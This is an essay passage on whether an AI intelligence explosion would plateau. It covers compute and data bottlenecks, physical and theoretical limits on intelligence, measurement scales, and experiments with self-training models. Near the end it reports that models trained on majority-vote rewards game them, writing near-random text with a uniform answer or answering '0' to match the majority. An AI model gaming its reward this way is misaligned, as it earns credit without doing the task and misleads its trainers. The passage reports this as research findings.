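Tadepalli leaves out the chips that companies use for experiments. If researchers need experiments to find out whether their ideas work, a million AI researchers may produce ideas much faster than the available chips can test them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power. They used 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper over this period while wages rose. If the companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, labour and computing power are probably good substitutes for each other.

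Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that extra AI labour could largely make up for a lack of chips. They then replaced the amount of computing power with the number of experiments, assuming that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the training of a leading model, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

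The same data can support both results. Suppose the price of computing power halves and wages stay the same, but models grow so much that a full-size experiment needs eight times as much computing power. Suppose also that a company keeps its staff constant and quadruples its spending on computing.

- It now uses eight times as much computing power per employee, at half the price. That suggests computing power replaces staff very well.
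- Each experiment costs four times as much, yet the company runs as many per employee as before. That suggests staff can't replace experiments at all.

The choice matters because a software explosion looks plausible only if σ is at least 1. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps the research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as knowledge grew, in which case human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

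Even a cap on research effort would allow a burst of progress. Suppose unlimited AI labour raises research effort tenfold, fixed computing power prevents any further rise, and λ and β in Jones's equation are both 1. If efficiency was growing at 100% a year before, it now rises tenfold in eleven months. By then ideas are ten times as hard to find, so growth is back to 100% a year, and the next tenfold rise takes nine years.

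We can't tell from the data which σ is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that it could make their estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. According to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments, which makes the ratio of research to training nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

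The higher estimate is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, although it is below the threshold of 1. But in the earlier table, a σ of 0.9 still allowed output to rise 512-fold, so a value just below 1 might hardly constrain an explosion in practice.

Researchers may also learn more from the same chips. If they could predict the result of a full-size experiment from one a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute they now use for one. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The advantage would have to keep growing, for example because more capable AI could make reliable predictions from ever smaller experiments. AI might also discard more bad ideas before testing them. But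 some problems appear only in large models, so small-scale tests would miss them.

Companies can also run more experiments by training smaller models. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can produce an equally capable model with a tenth of the chips, and so run ten full-size experiments instead of one. Companies have usually used such gains to build larger or better models, because they were competing to have the best one, but a company more interested in research could use them to run more experiments.

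Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign extra staff to some research teams and extra chips to others, then compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### Steps that take time

Some steps take a long time even when money and labour are plentiful. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) give approximate times for several of them in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The table adds typical times for designing a chip and processing a silicon wafer, and Ord's estimate for new chip-printing machines.

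| Step | Usual length | How AI might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the software around a model | seconds to weeks | write and test new versions automatically |
| Training a leading model from scratch | about 3 months | more efficient training, or smaller models |
| Designing a new AI chip | about 2 years or more | do most of the design and checking |
| Processing one batch of wafers | about 3 months | remove steps or waiting time |
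| Making as many chips as already exist | about 1 year | increase the output of existing plants |
| Building a chip plant | several years | better construction methods and robots |
| Developing a new kind of chip-printing machine | decades | better designs and fewer failed prototypes |

The steps near the top could probably shrink the most, since they involve little besides computation, while those lower down require building machines and processing materials. Davidson and colleagues expect the delays to shorten during an intelligence explosion, but not to disappear. A company could also avoid some delays. For example, it wouldn't have to wait a year for the world's stock of chips to double if it could use a larger share of the existing chips for its next model.

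Training from scratch matters most for a software explosion, because many improvements take effect only in a new model. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concluded that retraining would slow an explosion but probably not prevent it, because AI could use some of its progress to shorten training runs.

Shorter training runs mean smaller improvements in each generation of models, at least until efficiency rises again. Suppose that training becomes ten times as efficient. A company could cut a three-month run to nine days and get a model no better than the last one. It could instead keep the three months and put ten times as much effective computation into the model, or split the gain, with a run of about four weeks and roughly three times the effective computation.

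More chips can also shorten a training run, but only up to a point. Training is a long series of small adjustments to the model, each of which starts from the result of the last. Chips can split the work within an adjustment, but they can't start the next one early. This is another case of Amdahl's law and one reason to expect a minimum generation time, although growth could still be very fast at that minimum.

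### Chips, electricity and money

AI's growth has depended on a rapidly increasing supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. They also cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though few figures are available after 2024.

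If both trends continued, the largest training runs would use a growing share of the world's chips. If the largest run started at a tenth of the world's capacity and grew 4.5-fold a year, it would need all of that capacity after about seven and a half years. Training runs would then have to grow more slowly, even if chipmakers met every target.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) projected that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Training compute would then keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Electricity was the tightest limit, followed by chip manufacturing. The study didn't look past 2030, so it doesn't imply that growth will end then.

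Electricity is a bottleneck partly because companies can often build a data centre faster than anyone can build the power station and power lines to supply it. They can reduce the delays by generating their own power or by spreading a training run over several sites. But no arrangement of sites can sustain the growth for long. If the largest training run drew one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its demand doubled every year, after nine years it would need as much electricity as the whole United States now generates.

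The money would run out on a similar timescale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the revenue of AI companies has grown about threefold a year, and much faster at some companies. If an industry took in $100 billion a year and kept tripling, its annual revenue would reach $24 trillion after five years and pass the present output of the world economy during the seventh. Companies can spend more than they earn for as long as investors expect large profits, but investors have a limited amount of money. Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, describes this possibility as running out of GDP.

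AI might raise that limit by making the economy grow faster. Chips also keep getting cheaper, so computing power could grow even after spending stopped rising. If a dollar bought 35% more computing power each year, constant spending would double the supply of new computing power about every 28 months. That would be a severe slowdown from doubling every few months, but not a plateau.

Public opposition can also restrict supply. At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects worth $85 billion had been cancelled over three years. Companies may be able to build elsewhere, so local opposition is more likely to delay growth than to cap it. A national law against large data centres would be harder to avoid.

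### Running out of text

Unlike chips and electricity, training data can be copied for almost nothing, but a model learns less from repeated text. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the stock of useful public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They expected leading models to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

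How much that would matter is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what looks like progress in algorithms has come from better data. Some of the improvement came from removing bad or duplicated training text, which companies can do only once. If he is right, part of the past growth in efficiency will be hard to repeat. But Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that better algorithms have mostly allowed models to learn more from the same data. If so, a limited supply of text might not matter much.

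Companies can also produce new data. In mathematics and programming, an AI can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that a computer confirms are correct. Cunningham and colleagues expect the supply of such problems to grow more easily than the supply of human writing, perhaps with AI designing them.

This works less well where nobody can check an answer quickly. Ord points out that the available data covers some subjects poorly, especially knowledge that is hard to put into words or that depends on a particular situation. A very intelligent system might lack certain skills simply because it had no way to practise them. Robots and records of people at work could supply some of the missing data, but collecting it takes time in the real world.

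### Shortages and lasting limits

A shortage delays growth but doesn't determine how far it can go, as a lasting limit does. Suppose the stock of chips has been doubling every seven months and then doesn't grow for two years. After those two years, it is about a tenth of what it would have been. If growth then resumes at its old pace, the stock still reaches every later level, but two years late.

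Most of the problems with chips and power stations are shortages in this sense. Manufacturers can make more, and high prices encourage them to. The total output of the economy is a more lasting limit, although it also rises over time. The supply of human writing lies in between, since people write slowly but AI companies may find substitutes.

A shortage can also have a permanent effect if it lasts long enough to change people's plans. If progress slowed for several years, investors might stop paying for larger data centres, and companies would lack the money to resume growth when chips became available. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small obstacles to selling AI could slow the growth of revenue, and therefore of computing power.

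If computing power for training did stop growing, progress might stop completely. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme equation for capability C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 100, capability (C) rises as algorithms (A) improve until A is also 100 and C is 10,000. Further improvements to the algorithms then have no effect. If T doubles to 200, the maximum capability quadruples to 40,000. Unlike diminishing returns, this kind of bottleneck produces a true plateau, which adding chips raises by increasing T.

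Some evidence supports a weaker version of this effect. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that improvements in algorithms had helped large models considerably more than small ones, so those improvements might have achieved much less if companies had not also been training larger models. But researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more chips every year. If they knew that the supply would stay fixed, they might look for different methods, and we have little evidence of how many they would find.

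METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, give a rough idea of how much progress would slow. Tadepalli uses an estimate that 46% of this growth comes from better software and the rest from more training compute. If training compute stopped growing but software kept improving at the same pace, the time horizon would double about every 285 days. His range of 31% to 71% for software's share gives a doubling time of six to fourteen months. Software progress might slow without new chips for experiments, or speed up as AI did more of the research.

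## Upper limits on intelligence and on the scales that measure it

Even if AI companies had all the chips, data and time they wanted, intelligence might level off because it reached a maximum. Hutter uses noughts and crosses to show that this is possible. A careful child can learn never to lose at the game, and no superintelligence can do better against a careful opponent. In a world containing only noughts and crosses, computers could become infinitely fast without causing an intelligence explosion.

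The best strategy in chess is to follow every line of play to its end and choose the move with the best guaranteed result. But there are roughly 10^44 legal positions, so in practice no computer can do this, and chess programs can only approach perfect play. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Draughts is simple enough for a computer to reach the upper limit of skill. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues finished a computation that had taken them 18 years, and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Their program can't lose, so no future program can beat it.

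### The most intelligent agent

The real world is far richer than any board game, and it isn't obvious that it has a best strategy. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a stock market. Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

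Υ = the sum of 2^(−K) × V over all environments that a computer could simulate

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and an environment whose program is ten bits longer than another's counts about a thousandth as much. The weighted total always lies between 0 and 1.

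A theoretical agent that Hutter calls AIXI has the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could be producing its observations. It discards those that contradict what it has seen and gives more weight to the shorter ones that remain. It then calculates how much reward each possible plan would bring on average, and takes the first step of the best plan. After seeing 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, for example, AIXI would expect a 0 next, because "repeat 01" is shorter than the programs that continue in some other way.

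Even AIXI can't reach the maximum score of 1, because no agent can do well in every world. For example, suppose two equally simple worlds each have two closed doors. In one world, the left door leads to lasting rewards and the right door leads to nothing. In the other, the doors are swapped. An agent that must choose a door permanently can only guess, so its average reward over the two worlds can't exceed half the maximum.

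No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to find out which programs ever produce an output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Real machines can only approach AIXI's score, as chess programs approach perfect play. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats AIXI as the upper bound of machine intelligence but notes a large gap between this theory and present AI.

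Genewein and colleagues also point out that limits on computation often describe the worst case, while approximate solutions may need far less computing. For example, a round trip through 20 towns has about 60 million billion possible routes, yet ordinary software finds an excellent one almost at once.

A serious weakness of the measure is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes which environments count as simple. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of language gives it a score close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter's theory makes it plausible that intelligence has an upper limit, but because of this weakness we can't use it to determine how close a given system is to that limit.

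### Six places to stop

An intelligence explosion might stop long before it came near AIXI. Ord lists six limits, and the explosion would end at the first one it could not get past.

| Limit | What can't improve any further | What might allow more progress |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | reasoning of any kind | nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | algorithms and hardware | more matter and energy |
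| The type of hardware | silicon chips | another kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | neural networks | another kind of program |
| Training data | what the available data can teach | new data, for example from experiments |
| The starting system | whatever this AI is able to improve | a different AI to start from |

An AI at the first limit would reason perfectly, but Ord notes that it would still have to run experiments to gain knowledge and could lose an unbalanced game. For example, the best possible chess player with only a king left loses to any competent opponent who has a king and a queen.

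The second limit rises as the AI gets more resources, but eventually it rises very slowly. The sun is only one of about 200 billion stars in our galaxy, but Ord points out that expansion beyond the solar system would at best be cubic, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. If AI spread in all directions at nearly the speed of light, its territory would be growing by about 3% a year after a century and by 0.3% a year after a millennium.

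A larger mind would also take longer to coordinate its thoughts. A signal takes about 0.04 seconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. A superintelligence the size of the galaxy could solve enormous problems, but it could not react quickly as a single mind.

Chess is an example of a limit that comes from the type of algorithm. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) describes an experiment with the chess program Stockfish on 100 positions from the middle of games. For each position, a search of 17 billion positions identified the three best moves. Smaller searches found one of these moves more often as they covered more positions, but only up to a point. A search of a billion positions did no better than one of eight million.

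This plateau came from Stockfish's method and was still short of perfect chess. Stockfish was being compared only with itself, and a longer search doesn't reveal moves whose value the program misjudges. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that evaluates positions with a neural network, beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match with 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second.

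The last limit in the table comes from the AI that starts the process. For example, an AI that keeps only changes that immediately raise its test scores may reach a design that every small change makes worse, even though a completely different design would be much better. Two intelligence explosions that began with different systems could therefore end at different levels. Ord warns that people often assume an explosion would continue to the first limit, and so imagine that it would end with a perfectly rational or all-knowing machine.

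### How much computing physics allows

We can estimate some of the hardware limits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which at room temperature is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules. One joule is therefore enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a simple calculation with 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. On that assumption, one joule could be enough for about 3 × 10^19 calculations. Today's chips manage about 10^13 per joule, so they could become about three million times as efficient.

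Most of that improvement would require a new kind of chip. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch AI that present chip technology can become only about 200 times as efficient, which would still be about 15,000 times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. Reversible computers, which never erase information, could in principle exceed that limit, but nobody has built a practical one.

A much higher limit applies to the speed of any computer. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can carry out at most about 5 × 10^50 elementary operations a second, more than 10^30 times as many as a present AI chip. To reach that speed, the computer would have to turn its whole mass into usable energy, at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. Lloyd's figure shows that a maximum exists, but engineering problems would stop progress much earlier.

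Forethought estimates how far "effective compute" could grow, meaning the amount of computing adjusted for the efficiency of the software.

| Source of growth | Possible increase | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 10^12 | 10^5 to learn as efficiently as a person, then about 10^7 more |
| Better chips | 10^6 | Landauer's limit |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 10^5 | a 100 times larger share of electricity, and 3,000 times more energy from sunlight |
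| More chips, with energy captured in space | a further 10^9 | all the energy the Sun emits |

Together these come to 32 orders of magnitude, or 23 without the energy from space. Davidson and colleagues convert the same figures into capability jumps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute. By that measure, there is room for about four such jumps from software alone, nearly eight with everything that could be done on Earth, and nearly eleven in total.

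The figure for software is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and that the first AI to match top experts will need 10^29. The gap between these numbers accounts for five of the twelve orders of magnitude. The other seven are the midpoint of a range from four to ten, based on guesses about how much better the AI's algorithms and training data could be than the brain's. Forethought calls its work a rough research note.

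In 2012 Hutter wrote that an intelligence explosion with a fixed amount of computing power seemed implausible, even with better algorithms, so he would presumably have expected less from software. He wrote this before the rapid gains in the efficiency of neural networks, and he did not estimate how far such gains could go.

If these estimates are roughly right, physical limits are too far away to cause a plateau soon at the present pace. If software became three times as efficient every year, it would take about 25 years to improve by 12 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might at some point double every day, though they stress that this is a theoretical possibility. At that rate, it would grow by 23 orders of magnitude in 76 days. An intelligence explosion could therefore reach physical limits soon after it began, while slower progress is more likely to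 reach one of the nearer limits on Ord's list first.

### How far ahead anyone can see

Extra computing power hardly raises the limits on performance in some tasks. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and plan for it, and that even an exponential increase in knowledge may let us predict only slightly further ahead.

In the paper's simplest example, an object jumps to a new position every second. Its next position, in metres, is the square of its present position minus 1.9. Starting at 0.5, the object moves back and forth between −2 and 2 and never repeats its pattern. The rule contains no randomness, but it is chaotic, which means any error in measuring the starting position grows exponentially.

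If the first measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times as accurate extends the forecast to only 74 seconds. Each tenfold gain in accuracy adds about four seconds, so doubling the 49 seconds would take a measurement several hundred billion times as accurate. No measurement is thought to be possible below the Planck length, about 10^(−35) metres, and even with an error that small, the forecast would last only about two and a half minutes.

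Weather is chaotic too. The paper cites research that puts the limit for detailed local forecasts at 15 to 16 days, however good the data. Forecasts today are useful for about ten days, so people are already fairly close to the limit.

An agent can also run short of information without chaos. In a game of twenty questions, each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of possibilities, so neither a superintelligence nor a person who asks good questions can be sure of identifying one object among more than 1,048,576. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes a related argument about self-improvement, using a model of a reasoning agent to show important limits to how much the agent can improve its predictions by modifying itself. New code may help the agent interpret the facts it has, but doesn't supply new ones.

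The AI researcher François Chollet concludes that intelligence as a whole has this kind of limit. In a post that Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes and disputes, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, where further work makes little difference once the ball is nearly round. This describes twenty questions well, but whether it also describes scientific research depends on how close people already are to the bound, which the comparison doesn't show.

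Even a small advantage in prediction can have large effects. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines might be only slightly more capable than people, if at all. Yet it calculates that a chess player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. A trader who could see five seconds further ahead than everyone else could dominate a stock market.

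An agent may also be able to control what it can't predict far ahead. Nobody can forecast for long how a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, will swing. But a machine can balance it upright by measuring its position many times a second and correcting each small error before it grows, which only requires predicting the next fraction of a second.

### Room above humans

Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that prediction has limits but finds no reason to think that people are generally close to them. His main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile test. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, predicted events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information.

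The tournament's organisers scored forecasts from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong, with 0.5 for someone who always says 50%. After the first year, the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead, though they worked part-time and mostly without special knowledge of the subject. If every question had been as chaotic as the jumping object, tripling their range would have required enormously better data.

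This shows a large gap between typical and excellent human forecasters. It is weaker evidence that an AI could forecast better than the best humans, who may already be near the limit for such questions. Sotala gives two reasons to think they are not near it. People can usually keep only about three causes and six steps in mind when they imagine how a situation will develop, while a computer model can include thousands of variables. Forecasters also did better in teams that shared information, and copies of an AI could share it much faster than people can read and write.

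Sotala adds that what counts as predictable depends on who is predicting. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Other subjects that now seem unpredictable might contain patterns that people have not noticed, but some may really be unpredictable. He cites a study in which experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded from it that the task was impossible.

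Hutter also doubts that people are near the upper limit of intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that this sequence should end with us, though he admits he can't rule that out. If people were already close to the limit, machines could still think faster and have more information, but they would not be much more intelligent in any other sense.

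### A plateau on one scale and not on another

Whether progress levels off can depend on how people measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose skill at time t is t, on a scale where 1 means perfect play. It improves steadily and becomes perfect at time 1. If we measure its skill as 1/(1 − t) instead, the same program scores 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999, and its score goes to infinity as t approaches 1. The change of scale alone turns a steady rise to a limit into singular growth.

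Hutter finds the first scale more natural, since a program with a skill of 0.999 plays only slightly better than one with 0.998. But he also suggests that among nearly perfect agents, a tiny advantage might decide which ones survive, as a fraction of a second can decide a race.

Ord gives a more practical example. An engineer can measure a machine's quality by its reliability (the share of tasks it does correctly) or by how long it usually runs between failures. Suppose an AI works through a project one step at a time and any mistake ruins the project.

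| Reliability per step | Average steps per failure | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 99% | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

The first column seems to flatten out, while the second grows tenfold each time. The rise from 99% to 99.99% hardly matters if an AI only has to answer single questions, but if it has to complete a project of 1,000 steps, the same rise turns almost certain failure into probable success.

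If the AI became perfectly reliable, the number of steps between failures would be infinite, but nothing physically impossible would have happened. Ord compares this with the infinity at a black hole's event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's equations of 1916. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from the coordinates he used, whereas the one at the centre of the black hole remained in every set of coordinates.

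METR's time horizons resemble the time between failures. Ord notes that even an infinite time horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR uses. The AI might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

Chess ratings raise the same problem. The usual Elo system turns the odds of winning into points, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and plays the same opponent every year, and the opponent never improves. For simplicity, the table ignores draws.

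| Year | Rating compared with the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program's rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, and its share of games won follows an S-curve with its inflection point in year 16. People could therefore correctly describe the same program as improving steadily, accelerating or approaching a plateau, depending on the measure. A percentage score on a fixed set of tasks also has to level off once an AI solves nearly all of them.

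Draws can also keep rating differences small. AlphaZero scored about 57% against Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win, which is a lead of only about 50 Elo points. If perfect chess is a draw, as most experts believe, two nearly perfect programs will draw almost every game and have almost equal ratings. Ratings can then plateau because the programs have few ways left to beat each other.

### What survives a change of scale

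All sensible scales rank systems in the same order. If an AI stops changing completely, its score stops changing on every scale. A plateau well below the maximum on one scale also appears as a plateau on most others. If Hutter's chess program levelled off at a skill of 0.6, for example, its score on the other scale would level off at 2.5. That scale turns a plateau into rapid growth only near perfection. Ord's limits from hardware, algorithms, data or the starting system would therefore produce plateaus on most ordinary scales if they took effect well below the maximum.

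Claims about the shape of growth depend on the scale used to measure it. If capability grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly. An improvement that shows diminishing returns on one scale may show increasing returns on another, and changing the scale can move or remove the growth curve's inflection point. Saying that one AI is "ten times as intelligent" as another is meaningless without a specified scale.

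Singular growth remains singular under a wider range of changes of scale. Ord calls two scales similar if growth without limit on either implies growth without limit on the other. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if one becomes infinite at a certain date, the other does too. But the logarithm gives much less warning. If capability is 1/(1 − t), it reaches 10,000 at t = 0.9999, when its natural logarithm is only 9.2. Reliability and time between failures are not similar, because time between failures can grow without limit but reliability can't exceed 100%.

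Measuring generation time avoids part of the problem, because it can be measured in months without choosing a scale for intelligence. Ord's Zeno condition depends only on how long the rounds take, so whether it holds doesn't depend on the scale. His boundlessness condition depends on the gains as measured on the chosen scale, so it can hold for the time between failures but never for reliability.

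Scales can also differ in which abilities they cover. Ord thinks today's kinds of AI might plateau on tasks whose answers a computer can't check, even if effective compute went to infinity. People could then remain better than AI at some kinds of intellectual work.

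## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI systems

When nobody can check an AI's answers, it can still judge them itself and train on those it rates as correct. Researchers have run this loop many times, and the gains usually shrink to almost nothing within a few rounds. They have also trained models on answers that a computer checks and had AI agents rewrite their own programs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that people use "self-improvement" for all of these methods and for systems that do AI research on their own. Most of the experiments change one part of an AI system and keep the rest fixed.

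### The gap between generating and verifying

A model can often recognise a good answer more easily than it can produce one. To exploit this, researchers have the model answer each question many times, ask it which answers are right, and train it on the ones it accepts. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the generation-verification gap as the rise in accuracy from discarding the rejected answers. If 60% of all the answers are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points, and one round of training can raise the model's accuracy by about that much.

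The gap closes because training removes the errors that the model can recognise. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones. When it judges them, it accepts all the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones, and rejects the other 20. Training on the 80 accepted answers, 60 of which are right, raises its accuracy to 75%. The remaining errors are all ones it can't recognise, so further rounds of judging remove nothing and its accuracy stays at 75%.

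Song and colleagues found much the same with four Qwen models of 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). On school mathematics problems, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The largest model levelled off about as quickly as the smallest. Part of the measured improvement in the two smallest models came only from learning to write answers in the required format.

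Training also made the answers less varied. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They had probably stopped producing some rare correct answers that they failed to identify as correct.

Gains from self-training may not accelerate even with a perfect judge. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used problems in a small artificial language for changing strings of text, where a program could check every answer exactly. Accuracy rose from round to round, but the gains did not accelerate. In every training run, the original model overtook the trained one when both had enough attempts. Training had made the model quicker to find solutions it could already reach. The experiment used only one artificial kind of problem, so the result may not hold for richer ones.

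How much a model can gain from judging its own answers depends on the task. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model that Song and colleagues tested was right 41% of the time, and doing so added less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, 9% of the same model's answers were right, but among the answers it accepted, 26% were. Smaller models gained nothing from judging their sudoku answers, although checking a sudoku only requires looking for repeated numbers.

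A model needs some ability before it can start improving itself. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model with one billion parameters raised its accuracy on logic puzzles from 7.8% to 8.4%, while one with four billion raised its accuracy by almost a third.

### When the judge improves too

In the example with 40 wrong answers, the model never got better at judging. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, let both abilities improve. If S is the model's ability to solve problems and V its ability when it can also choose among its own answers, a simplified version of their equations is

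dS/dt = a(V − S)

dV/dt = b(V − S)

The gap V − S drives both kinds of progress. If a is larger than b, solving catches up with judging and the gap shrinks exponentially. By the time it has closed, S has risen by

a/(a − b) × the original gap

If judging doesn't improve at all, S rises by the size of the original gap. If judging improves half as fast as solving, S rises by twice the gap, and if it improves 90% as fast, by ten times the gap. If a and b are equal, the gap never closes and S keeps rising in a straight line. Sun and colleagues assume that a is larger than b, so their model always produces a plateau.

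The measurements fit this assumption fairly well. Over ten rounds of training, curves that approach a limit exponentially explained more than 90% of the variation in how uncertain a model was about its answers. One small model, Phi-4-mini, improved from 30% to 45% on competition mathematics and from 73% to 89% on school mathematics, measured on the problems it had trained on. But the curves don't describe these gains in accuracy, and a model can become more certain without being right more often.

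Sun and colleagues also gave the models some answers from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. This raised final accuracy on competition mathematics by one to three percentage points, and the round in which the answers were added hardly mattered. On school mathematics, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and slightly lowered another model's accuracy. Outside answers raise the limit only if they are better than those the model could already produce itself.

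More recent work tries to raise b by training the judge as well. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that feedback from a trained judge improved a model by 30% beyond the level at which ordinary training had stopped. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the model that judges the answers also writes the problems, and earlier rounds of training improve it at both tasks. Such loops may run longer before they level off, but researchers would have to run them for many more rounds to find out whether they avoid a plateau altogether.

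### When a model rewards itself

Many of today's models learn through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem, receives a reward if it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. If nobody knows the correct answer, the model's most common answer can be used instead. For example, the model answers the question 32 times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward.

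In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model train itself without the correct answers. At its best, the model solved about twice as many new competition problems as before. On two of the three sets of training problems, its peak performance matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the model trained with the correct answers kept improving slowly.

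After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers agree. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly but then answered "0" to match the majority.

Voting would have a limit even without this trick. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that voting drives a model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. If 55% of its answers to a question are right, training pushes that share towards 100%, but if 40% are right and 45% agree on the same mistake, training pushes the share of right answers towards zero. If learning from one question didn't affect the others, the model's final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which its most common answer was right at the start.

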